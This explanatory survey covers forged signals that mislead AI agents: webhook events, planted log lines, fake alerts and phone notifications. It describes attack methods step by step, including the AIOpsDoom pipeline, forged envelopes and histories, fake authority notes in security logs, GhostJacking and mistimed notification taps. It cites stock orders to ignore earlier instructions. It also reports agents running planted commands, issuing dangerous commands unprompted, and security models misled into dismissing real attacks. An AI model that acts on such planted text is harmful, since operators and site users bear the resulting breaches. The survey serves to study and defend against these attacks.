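# Forged system signals and AI agents that act on unverified notifications

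## How agents receive events, and what it means to forge one

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine, while other agents answer email, shop, operate phones or maintain servers. An agent learns about its surroundings mostly through text, such as alerts, log lines, phone notifications and the output of commands it has run. A signal is any message that an agent takes as a report on the state of its environment. A forged signal is one whose apparent source, type or history is false, or a genuine one in which an attacker has planted a false report. Forged signals are hard to defend against because the agent may act on them while still doing its assigned task. For example, an operator who tells an agent to keep a website running wants it to restart, reinstall or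 delete things when there is a fault, and the agent will do the same in response to a convincing false report.

### The agent loop

The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a programmer asks Codex why a build is failing.

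1. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step. In Codex this starts as a list of items, each with a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority. Before the programmer's question the harness inserts items of its own, such as a developer message on which folders the agent may write to.
2. A server arranges the list into one prompt and turns it into tokens, the integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens in reply.
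3. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance a command that prints the build log.
4. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the context as text, and sends the lot back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for agents in general.

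Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, including earlier tool calls and their results. The model's only record of what it did a minute ago is therefore this context, and it has no separate, protected memory. A message's role also doesn't reliably show who wrote it. For example, Codex inserts an item containing the current folder and the user's shell, and gives it the role "user" although no user typed it. This is harmless, but it shows that the harness's code assigns roles and can assign them to any text.

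### Where events come in

In the loop as described, the model receives only what it requests, but other signals can arrive without a request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a preview feature for receiving them. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* contrasts this feature with ordinary tool servers, which the model queries during a task and which push nothing into the session.

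Anthropic's *Channels reference* gives a small example of a webhook, an automatic web request that one system sends to another when something happens. A program on the user's machine listens on a local port. A monitoring system sends its request there, and the program passes the body to Claude Code, which wraps it in a tag and places it in the context. If events arrive while the model is busy, they all enter the context together at the next turn. The model then starts reading files, running commands, "or whatever the message calls for". The terminal shows the user a one-line summary of the event, but not the tagged text the model received.

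The harness automatically fills in the tag's source attribute with the configured name of the program that passed the event on. The attribute doesn't identify who sent the request to that program, and in the simplest version of the example, anything that can reach the port can put text in front of the model. Anthropic calls such an ungated channel a route for prompt injection and tells developers to check each sender against a list before forwarding anything. The check has to cover the individual sender, because checking only the chat room would let through everyone in it.

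| What enters the context | How it gets there | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| System and developer messages | The harness or the model's provider writes them, and the harness adds more when settings change | Role |
| The user's request | The user types it | Role |
| Tool result | The harness runs the tool and appends its output | Item type, and an ID that ties it to the call |
| Webhook event or chat message | An outside system sends it and the harness inserts it | Tag with a source name |
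| Phone notification or dialog | It appears on the screen that the agent is reading | Its look and position |

Most of the marks in the right-hand column reach a language model as more tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a continuous stream of instructions, questions, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning, separated by tags. By convention, the model should use text marked with a tool tag but never obey instructions in it. Developers train models to follow this convention, but nothing enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database engine can keep a query separate from the values inserted into it, so that no value ever runs as a command, whereas a language model only predicts the next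 token from all the text so far.

Ye and colleagues tested how much role tags matter inside a model by training simple classifiers on its internal activations to recognise which tag surrounded a passage. They put identical text inside every kind of tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. They scored 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so the phrasing, rather than the tags, marked them as reasoning inside the model. One conversation about gardening is weak evidence, but the same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was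 lowest to 70% where it was highest.

### Four questions about one alert

Suppose a company has connected its monitoring service to an agent that looks after its online shop. The agent receives an alert that the checkout is failing. The alert includes error text naming a newly installed payment library as the cause and a recommendation to go back to the old version. Anyone acting on the alert should first ask four questions, which are easy to confuse.

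A message sent to a webhook may come from the monitoring service or from someone else who found the webhook's address. Authentication checks that a message came from the sender it names and that nobody altered it on the way. The usual method is a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key.

The service that delivers a message may have written only part of it. In this alert, the monitoring service supplied the time and severity but copied the error text from the server's log, and logs record what visitors to the site send in. A stranger may therefore have written the one line on which the agent's diagnosis depends. Finding out requires the alert's provenance, the record of where each piece came from and what it passed through. Security researchers often assume that an attacker can write content that a trustworthy service then delivers. The threat model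 of *Agent-Sentry* (2026) supposes that all retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering, but it lets the attacker plant malicious text in the sources the agent reads. Choi and colleagues assume that every outside service is honest and works correctly, and that the attacker merely posts a comment or sends an email. They point out that even within a single email, the mail service sets the sender field while whoever wrote the email controls the entire subject and body.

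Then there is the matter of whether the alert is true. A monitor can be wrong with no attacker anywhere near it. And an attacker can mislead an agent without giving it a single order, as Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, stress. They propose a condition for sound judgement. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data the agent has to read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches. Let δ be an addition to the data that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The agent's judgement is sound if, for every such δ,

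J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Their example is a scientific paper padded with praise of itself, which should get the same review as the paper without the padding. The planted log line does not change the real cause of the fault, so the condition likewise requires the agent to reach the diagnosis it would have reached without the line. This is harder because praise is recognisable, whereas a false error message looks like any other. The agent cannot tell from the alert which line was added, so it would have to check the installation records or the checkout itself.

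The last requirement is authority, the right of a source to have its message acted on. The alert could be authentic, written entirely by the monitoring service, and true, but the service might still lack the authority to order a software change at night if the company leaves that decision to the engineer on call. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, separates an agent's beliefs, intentions and permissions. New tool results keep changing the beliefs, while the permissions usually stay as they were set at the start. A false alert can therefore do damage without new permissions, by changing what the agent does with the ones it has.

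Qu and colleagues want every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, but they allow delegation, so a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe has authorised the steps in it. The agent on night duty has a similar delegation, such as "deal with alerts". Whether that covers a restart, a library change or a deletion depends on how carefully someone set the limits. A loose instruction gives the monitoring service a lot of authority that nobody intended. Claude Code's channels can be set to relay permission prompts to a chat app, and every sender on the approved list can then approve or deny the agent's use of tools as well as send it messages. Anthropic advises users to list only people they trust with that power.

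### Three routes to a forged signal

The simplest way to forge an event is to put false content in a genuine channel that the agent reads. In one case from *MobileProbe* (2026), a set of attacks on phone agents, the user asks the agent to confirm a meeting by email. A passage planted in the email claims that the sender's phone number has changed and requests an extra confirmation by text message. When the attack works, the agent answers the email and also texts the meeting time to the attacker. Authenticating the mail server would not have prevented this, because the server delivered the email correctly. Planted log entries work in the same way on agents that run servers.

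Forging the envelope takes more skill. The envelope is everything around the content that indicates where it came from, including the sender, the type of message and its place in the history. An attacker can fake it from outside, for example by posting to an unguarded webhook in the monitoring service's name. When a language model reads the message, the attacker can also write a fake envelope inside the content, because delimiters, the characters or tags that mark where one field, message or tool result ends and the next begins, are also text. Choi and colleagues give the example of an email whose body imitates the start of a second email, from a sender called Alice. The model reads two emails, one of them from Alice, although the mail program has only one, from the attacker.

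An attacker can forge the type of a message in the same way. In another *MobileProbe* case, the user wants a content filter in the social network app Mastodon, built from keywords in a local file. The attacker shows a fake dialog inside the app, and the agent accepts its suggestion and adds a keyword that isn't in the file. An attacker can also forge history. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) lists an attack whose text appears to add earlier messages from the user and the agent to the context. The agent then proceeds as if the user had already told it to email an important plan to an outside address. Since the context is the only history the model has, it has no separate memory to check the false messages against.

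The remaining route requires no imitation, because the harness itself labels outside input as trusted. For example, the programmer who connected the alerts might have thought of them as the system's own messages and had the harness insert them under the developer role. The night-time alert would then carry a real developer label, which the model would read correctly, but the label would be wrong because the alert came from outside. Training the model to follow role labels more closely would make this problem worse, because it would act on mislabelled alerts more reliably.

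Claude Code can relay permission prompts to a chat channel, where a reply of "yes" and a five-letter code approves the request without passing through the model. If the code matches an open request, the harness treats this outside text as the user's own decision. A check on the sender keeps strangers out, and Anthropic tells developers to enable the feature only for channels that have one.

### Instruction injection and agent data injection

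Most research on these attacks uses the term indirect prompt injection, which means an attack through content the agent reads while working rather than through its user's request. The idea dates from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which pointed out that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper demonstrated on Microsoft's Bing Chat that instructions hidden from human readers on a web page could take effect once the model read the page, and it named email as another means of delivery.

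Choi and colleagues divide the attack according to what the model mistakes the planted text for. In instruction injection it takes the text for an instruction. In agent data injection, the category they introduced in 2026, it takes the text for trusted data, such as a sender's name or a tool result. With the alert from the online shop, the two would go like this:

- Instruction injection: the error text orders the agent to drop its work and send the shop's passwords to an outside address. The model takes this for an order from its operator and complies.
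- Agent data injection: the error text has the layout of a second alert, from the company's security team, with a healthy file named as the cause of the fault. The model carries on with the repair it was there to do, and deletes the file.

Choi and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, with no defences beyond the model's own training. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, and agent data injection succeeded in 49.1% of 108. The 0.2% figure may understate the risk because it comes from an existing benchmark of attacks, and Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injected instructions largely by recognising familiar patterns. They cite human testers who succeeded nearly every time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. Still, the gap between the two rates is far too wide for that alone to explain, so training the model to resist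 planted instructions had evidently done little to protect it from planted facts.

Some forged signals fit neither category. If the stranger's log line only claims that the payment library is broken, with no order in it and no false sender, the model correctly reads it as a log line but believes the claim. Choi and colleagues similarly distinguish their attack from one that plants invented work experience in a résumé, which the screening model reads as ordinary untrusted text. Their definition also excludes the mislabelling harness, because they assume the agent's software works correctly.

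## Operations agents misled by planted log entries

Agents that keep websites and servers running spend much of their time reading telemetry, the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that a computer system produces about itself. Logs record individual events such as errors, metrics measure quantities such as memory use over time, and traces follow a single request through the services that handle it. Engineers call the use of AI for this work AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an attacker can write to.

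### How a visitor's text gets into the logs

When a visitor asks a shop's website for a page that doesn't exist, the server replies with a "404" error and writes a line to its log so that an engineer can later work out what went wrong. To be useful, the line has to include the address the visitor asked for. It often also includes the referrer, which is the page the visitor claims to have come from, and the user agent, which is text that identifies the browser. The visitor's own software supplies all of these and the server copies them unchanged, so a visitor can put a sentence about a broken payment library in the shop's log by using it as the page address.

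In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that triggering errors is the most reliable way to plant text in logs, because well-designed software logs a failure together with the input that caused it. In one of their examples, from a demonstration social network, a request to follow a non-existent user produces a log line stating that the user isn't registered. The supposed username, which can be a sentence or two long, appears in the middle of that line.

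The attacker controls only part of each entry. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) separates the fields that a cloud provider determines itself, such as the credential behind a request, from those the client supplies, such as file names and user agents. The provider is right to record the client's fields exactly as received, since investigators need them. Signing the log wouldn't help here, because the attacker's text was already in the entry when the server wrote it.

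An attacker can also make one field look like a whole record. The security vendor Straiker demonstrated this with a failed login whose username was laid out like a health alert in OpenTelemetry, a widely used telemetry format. An operations agent reviewing failed logins mistook the username for a real alert.

Text planted in a log can mislead an agent only if it reaches that agent. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Seymour catalogued which attacker-written fields survive the transfer into a company's central security log system and tested whether they could steer the agents reading from it.

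### From alert to repair

An operations agent starts work in response to an alert, a support ticket or a timer. It queries the telemetry over several rounds, and may run commands to inspect the system, until it reaches a diagnosis. It then submits the diagnosis with a proposed repair. In some companies an engineer reads the proposal and carries out the repair, while in others an agent carries it out directly.

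*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that slows down after a routine update. The agent should look up recent changes, run a few queries to distinguish between possible causes, and propose undoing the update. Any actual change should then pass automatic checks and a trial on a small part of the system. The survey, which covers research up to August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or carry out repairs, the stage at which a wrong diagnosis causes damage.

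Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsDoom, a tool that automatically plants wrong diagnoses. They assume an attacker who knows nothing about the target's internal systems and has access only to its public website.

1. Reconnaissance. The attacker scans the target for open ports and identifies the software behind them, often down to the version. A crawler records the requests that a browser makes while someone uses the site, which gives a list of places that accept input.
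2. Writing the explanation. The tool generates a short text in two parts. The first, which the authors call the lead, gives a false cause for the errors the agent will be investigating. The second, the body, recommends a repair that would leave the system insecure. Details from the reconnaissance, such as the name of the web server, make the text fit the target.
3. Fuzzing. Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see what happens. AIOpsDoom puts the text into one input after another, including headers, cookies and form fields, and also requests pages that don't exist. It sends the requests in random order, because agents often look only at the most recent telemetry.
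4. Activation. The flood of failed requests looks like a fault in the site and is usually enough to set off an alert. Where the agent runs on a timer, the attacker can wait.

In one test on the demonstration social network, the false explanation attributed the 404 errors to an outdated web server and recommended adding a new software source and upgrading from it. The attacker controlled that source, so the upgrade would have installed software of the attacker's choice. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, first read metrics on network errors, dropped packets and memory. At its fifth step it fetched the web server's logs, which contained the planted text, and then submitted the attacker's diagnosis and repair as its own.

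The agent also looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not included, and added it to the diagnosis. This accurate detail, which no outsider should know, would have made the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer reviewing the proposal.

The alert in this case was genuine. The site had produced many errors, so an agent that checked the error count would have found it correct. Only the explanation was false, because the attacker's own requests had caused the errors.

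### Adversarial reward-hacking

Pasquini and colleagues call this kind of text adversarial reward-hacking. In machine learning, reward hacking means meeting a stated objective through a shortcut the designers didn't want. An operations agent's objective is to find a cause and a repair. The planted text supplies both with very little work, so the agent reaches a harmful answer while still doing its assigned task. The attacker creates this shortcut on purpose, whereas in ordinary reward hacking the system finds one that already exists. The name is somewhat loose, since the agent receives no reward while it works.

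To test whether their explanations mattered, the researchers replaced them with ten standard prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, followed by the same harmful repair. They ran each three times against GPT-4o in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in about half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap between planted orders and planted facts.

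The main experiment used AIOpsLab, a public test suite for operations agents. It covered three demonstration applications (the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were adding the attacker's software source, going back to a version with a known security hole, and weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, and used another language model to judge this. A manual check of 20 runs found no errors in its judgements.

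The attack's average success rate over the 180 trials was 90%, though the paper's separate breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make it 88.9%. GPT-4o accepted the attacker's repair in 96% of trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%. Of the three repairs, rolling back to an old version succeeded most often, at 93%, probably because engineers often do that after a bad update.

The number of planted records mattered less than their form. For every 100 requests, the fuzzer left about 75 planted records in the social network, 22 in the hotel site and five or six in the shop. But the attack succeeded more often against the shop (92%) than against the hotel site (82%). The hotel site recorded only the web addresses of requests, where codes replace spaces and punctuation, and this garbled the false explanation.

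The researchers also tested agents that ran on a schedule with no alert, using the agent and model combination that had been hardest to fool. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

These rates probably overstate what an attacker would achieve during a real outage. The applications had no real faults during the tests, so the planted explanation didn't have to compete with a true one. However, an attacker can choose a time when nothing else is wrong, and can try again after a failure. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also old models, and the drop from one to the other suggests that later models might detect more of the planted entries, since error lines in a log rarely contain advice on how to fix the error.

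### Cleaning the telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes visitors' text from logs before the agent reads them. They argue that logs are more regular than web pages or emails. A program writes each kind of log line from a fixed pattern, so software can tell the program's own words from the visitor's input. An agent can mostly find a broken server without that input, whereas an agent that summarises web pages needs text from strangers.

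Before the agent goes into service, the operator prepares the defence by running AIOpsDoom's own crawler and fuzzer against the application, with a harmless marker string in place of the false explanation. A visitor could have put text wherever the marker appears in the telemetry. For each line containing the marker, a language model writes a pattern that picks out the fields where it appeared. Software tests each pattern against sample lines, and the model tries again if the pattern fails.

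While the agent works, AIOpsShield compares incoming telemetry with these patterns and replaces every untrusted value with a neutral label. A false explanation entered as a username becomes something like "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still link a hundred errors to a single username. AIOpsShield leaves the original logs unchanged for human investigators.

The setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. They then tested whether the agent could still do its job by running 12 fault-finding tasks three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

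That second result is weaker than it looks. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time, with or without the defence, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any loss. The 12 tasks also cover only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and a missing database user, and neither is related to what visitors type. If an online shop crashes whenever someone orders a product with an accent in its name, the engineer needs to see the name, but AIOpsShield would hide it.

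The security result holds for the attacks the authors tested, and they acknowledge gaps. If the fuzzer misses a way into the logs, no pattern covers it. Some programs write messages too irregular for a pattern to capture, and the language model's patterns may contain mistakes, so the authors recommend that a person check them. An update that adds new log messages would presumably require running the setup again. The defence covers only telemetry, so an attacker who can plant text in another source, such as a tool the agent uses, bypasses it completely.

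### Commands planted in cloud logs

A second study, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), tested more models on the narrower question of whether an agent would run a command simply because it was recommended in a log. Shah wrote 42 log texts and stored them in real Amazon cloud accounts, among application logs, error reports, software build output and similar records. Ten were harmless. The other 32 contained a planted command, such as one to give an account extra permissions, send data elsewhere or download and run a program. Some were obvious and labelled as a system override, while others were written as routine advice and cited the number of an invented company procedure.

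Shah gave eight models tools for reading logs and for running commands. The harness intercepted each command and recorded it without running it. Each model worked under three sets of instructions:

- The "active" instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems.
- The "passive" instructions added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes.
- The "encouraged" instructions required it to use its tools and carry out any fix it identified.

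Each model received each text five times under each set of instructions, which gives 160 trials per model with planted commands and 50 with harmless logs. The table shows how often the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word, and how often the model issued any dangerous command.

| Model | Planted command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Any dangerous command on harmless logs, active | Planted command, passive |
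|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Disguising the planted text made a large difference. GPT-4o refused one obvious text in all five trials but obeyed a disguised one that cited an invented procedure in all five. Mistral's Devstral model ran the command in a disguised text of that kind, explaining that the logs documented the solution.

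The harmless logs provide a baseline for interpreting the rest of the table. Shah calls the rate of any dangerous command the influence rate, but a model might issue such commands whatever the log contains. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15.6% of trials with planted commands and in 18% of trials without them, so its influence rate is not evidence that the attacks influenced it. The first column does contain such evidence, because the model ran the planted command word for word in 14 trials, which it is unlikely to have done by chance.

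By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials with planted entries, compared with none of 50 with harmless logs. The planted entries seem to have pushed it towards riskier repairs of its own, though I would not rely on the size of the difference.

 The harmless set contains only ten texts, and an untested list of text patterns decided which commands counted as dangerous.

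Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands on 44% of harmless logs. Some of these logs described incidents that engineers had already resolved and included the commands they had used, to test whether a model would run them again. An agent that does this is hazardous even without an attacker.

Telling the models not to execute fixes worked for nearly all of them. Only Llama still ran planted commands at a substantial rate, and no model issued a dangerous command on the harmless logs. But under this instruction the agent no longer repairs anything. An operator who wants an agent that makes no changes could also withhold the tools for making them, which works even if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

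The "encouraged" instructions had mixed effects. On the six texts meant to make the agent download or run an attacker's program, GPT-4o acted on them in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, but Llama did so in 19, down from 29. Neither Claude model acted on any of the six under any instructions.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Shah also counted how often each model flagged the planted text as suspicious. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 115 of 160 trials and Opus 4.6 in 128. Because both models also issued dangerous commands, Shah concludes that detecting an attack doesn't prevent a model from acting. The totals don't establish this, because the detections and the dangerous commands may all have occurred in different trials. Sonnet's 115 detections and 31 trials with dangerous commands add up to 146, and Opus's 128 and 25 add up to 153, both below 160.

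In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a text as suspicious and removed the address to which the command would have sent data. It then ran the rest of the command and changed a setting on a live system, which was part of what the attacker wanted.

A model can also avoid running a planted command without flagging the planted text. Kimi K2.5 flagged the text in only 34 trials but ran the command in just 19, so in at least 107 trials it did neither. Counting flags would therefore be a poor way to measure an operations agent's safety.

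Separate filters, which scan text for prompt injections before or while a model reads it, did much worse than the models. Of Shah's 32 attack texts, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source classifier from the company ProtectAI caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results, so it could not catch any. According to Shah, the filters detect the same texts once the surrounding log formatting is removed. He suggests that timestamps, error levels and service names make the text look like ordinary operational material.

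Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with AIOpsDoom. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of the false explanations, and DataSentinel, a research detector, missed 85%. None of the three flagged any harmless text. These filters look for signs of an attempt to redirect the model, so it is not surprising that they pass text that only gives a wrong reason for an error. Shah reports that checking the agent's commands caught some attacks that the input filters had missed, but he gives no rates.

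### A higher success rate on the same model

Sonnet 4.6 scored zero in *LogJack* but soon proved vulnerable to GhostJacking, an attack that researchers from the security company Tenet presented at DEF CON in August 2026. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6.

The attacker sends a request that the firewall at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic, is bound to block. The request's user agent field contains text that resembles the output of a security scanner and describes a problem with the site's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that blocking the request puts this text in the firewall's log. Later, an engineer asks an agent to review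 the blocked request. The agent changes the DNS records to fix the supposed problem, and the site's visitors and email can then go to the attacker.

Several things could account for the difference between 0% and 90%. Shah used a fixed set of handwritten texts and a simple agent of his own, while Tenet attacked a commercial coding agent with access to a real service's controls. Tenet may also have tuned its wording to the target. SecurityWeek describes a related lab test in which one AI agent devised an attack on another, learning from each refusal what wording the target would accept. Tenet sells protection against such attacks and ran the tests behind the 90% figure itself, so that figure needs independent confirmation. Even so, a model's perfect score on a fixed set of texts is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can keep rewriting them.

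Tenet's other two attacks relied on exposed keys rather than error messages. Datadog and Sentry, which collect telemetry from their customers' software, issue keys that let a web page report its own errors. Companies often leave these keys visible in the page, and Tenet found more than 2,700 for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. Anyone with a key can submit a complete log entry, including an invented error and fix, rather than controlling only a single field. AIOpsShield's setup looks for text that arrives through the application's public interface, so it might miss entries sent directly to the collecting service.

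Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyses errors for customers. Seer read the false entry and returned the attacker's fix as its own finding, and a coding agent that trusted Seer carried it out. The coding agent had received the fix as the analysis of a known service, with no field left that a cleaning program could mark as written by an outsider.

### Logs that make a security model dismiss an attack

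In the cases so far, the attacker wants the agent to act, but an attacker may also want to hide a break-in. Companies use language models to read security logs and decide which events deserve attention. If the model labels a break-in as harmless, nobody investigates it. The attack doesn't require the model to have any tools.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and attempts to run database commands through a web form, and added a planted text to one field of each malicious log. The model had to label the log, summarise it or recommend a response. There were four kinds of planted text:

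- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note from the head of the security team approving the entry
- forged structure, in which the text imitates the end of the log and adds a verdict as if an analyst had written it
- an order made to look like encoded data

When the model had no defences, neither direct orders nor fake encoded data ever got it to label a malicious log as harmless, but false claims of authority did in 68% of cases. Because the model made no such mistakes with the first two kinds of text, its ordinary error rate on these logs must be close to zero, so the false claims caused almost all of the mislabelling.

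Summaries were easier to corrupt. Forged structure succeeded on 96% of them, where success meant that the summary left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. The corrupted summaries almost never called the log harmless outright, so a program that searched for that label would have missed nearly all of them. Forged structure also succeeded on 39% of recommended responses, usually by producing advice to do nothing about a real attack.

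Pandey and Bhujang then compared three simple defences. The first put each field between tags and told the model that field values were untrusted. The second added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags and the warning but restricted the model to a few fixed answers. Averaged over all tasks and all kinds of text, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3%, 13.2% and 11.8% respectively.

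Two of the four kinds hardly work, which lowers the averages, but an attacker wouldn't choose among them at random. Even with the defence that had the best average, false authority led the model to label 33% of malicious logs as harmless, and forged structure corrupted 38% of summaries. Restricting the model's answers can't prevent this, because it has already misread the log by the time it picks one.

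The study covers one small model and artificial logs, so its percentages may not carry over to other systems. The study's own failed prediction supports this caution. A simulated analyst based on earlier research predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time on undefended labelling, but the real rate was zero.

The attack also depends on whether the planted entry reaches the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models that summarised logs selected by a search step. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs overall, but in 60.4% when there were ten logs and one was poisoned. With 100 logs and one poisoned, the success rate was zero because the search never selected the poisoned log, so this result doesn't measure the models' resistance. Security teams can't rely on a large volume of logs for protection, since analysts routinely narrow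 their searches to a few suspicious events, and the attacker's is likely to be among them.

At least one commercial product had this weakness. The security company Tenable (2025) found that text planted in a user agent field could steer Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers, when it summarised logs. The operator saw the summary but had to open another panel to see the log entry with the planted text. Google has since fixed the flaw, SecurityWeek reported.

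AIOpsShield's remedy of hiding visitors' text doesn't transfer well to security work, because analysts need to see what an intruder typed to tell a break-in from a mistyped address. The problem is acute for Manivannan and Alharthi's agent, which investigates activity on a decoy file store. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the store, so everything visitors write there comes from someone suspicious. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend that the software that groups events into incidents use only the fields the provider derives. The model would still see the client's text, but shortened, with special characters neutralised, and marked as data. Their prototype implements only the first recommendation. Pandey and Bhujang's tags and warnings are a partial test of marking text as data. They cut the success rate of false authority on labels from 68% to 15%, but forged structure still corrupted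 75% of summaries.

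## Phone agents misled by notifications

An operations agent sees log entries only when it queries them, but a phone notification arrives without any request, often in the middle of a task, and appears on top of whatever app is open. Anyone who knows the phone's number can trigger one by sending a text message, and so can anyone able to message the user on apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. The sender of a text message can therefore put text on the screen without any permission from Android. An app needs a special permission to draw over another app, and *MobileProbe* notes that Android doesn't grant it by default.

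Some phone agents operate the phone as a person would. The harness takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as tapping a button, and the harness performs it. These agents see a notification whenever one is on the screen. Voice assistants such as Google's Gemini can instead fetch notifications with a tool when the user asks for them. Researchers have found ways to mislead both kinds of agent.

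### Content and timing

*Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, February 2025) introduced the term active environment injection. The attacker disguises interference as an ordinary part of the operating system and triggers it while the agent is working, instead of leaving it on a page for the agent to find. The paper used text messages because an attacker who relied on an app's notifications would first have to get that app onto the phone.

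The researchers' notifications could mislead an agent through their content or timing. In the content attack, the agent takes a screenshot that includes the notification, and the model acts on the text. Android displays only about 40 characters of a collapsed notification, so the text has to be short. In their standard text, the researchers claimed that the agent's task was finished, so an agent that believed it would stop early.

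The timing attack uses the time between the screenshot and the action, called the reasoning gap. The model needs several seconds to decide what to do, and the agent doesn't check the screen during that time. If a notification arrives in the gap, the agent acts on a screen that has changed. The notification's text can be harmless, because the model doesn't read it before acting.

### One mistimed tap

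Chen, Hu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent on GPT-4o had to press a Save button at its sixth step. The attack went as follows:

1. The harness took a screenshot with the Save button visible and sent it to the model.
2. The model worked out that it should press Save. GPT-4o took about nine seconds on average for a step in this test suite.
3. Meanwhile the researchers sent a text message. Launching the attack took about 1.2 seconds, so the notification appeared well before the model had finished.
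4. The harness carried out the tap, which landed on the notification and opened the phone's messaging app.

The model's reasoning was the same as in a run without the attack, and its decision was correct for the screenshot it had received. The error occurred because Android delivers each tap to whatever is at that position at that moment, and the agent cannot specify that a tap is meant only for the Save button.

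A mistimed tap can also expose the agent to the content attack, because its next screenshot shows the messaging app with the attacker's message open. In some of the researchers' runs, agents then treated the message as true and ended the task.

This kind of error can happen without an attacker. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to send a message when a phone call comes in, and the tap meant for the send button answers the call.

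### The 2025 results

Chen, Hu and colleagues ran 61 easy tasks from AndroidWorld, a public test suite that uses an emulated phone. They also ran 45 tasks in popular apps using another agent, AppAgent. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen-VL-Max, GLM-4V-Plus and two small open models. All five models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

The paper's headline figure is a success rate of up to 93% when both attacks were combined. This came from GLM-4V-Plus, which completed only 13% of the AndroidWorld tasks without an attack and 11% under attack. The rate is so high because the researchers counted the content attack as successful if the agent took fewer steps than in a clean run, and the combined attack as successful if that happened or the agent tapped the notification. An agent may take fewer steps by chance, and comparing pairs of clean runs would show how often.

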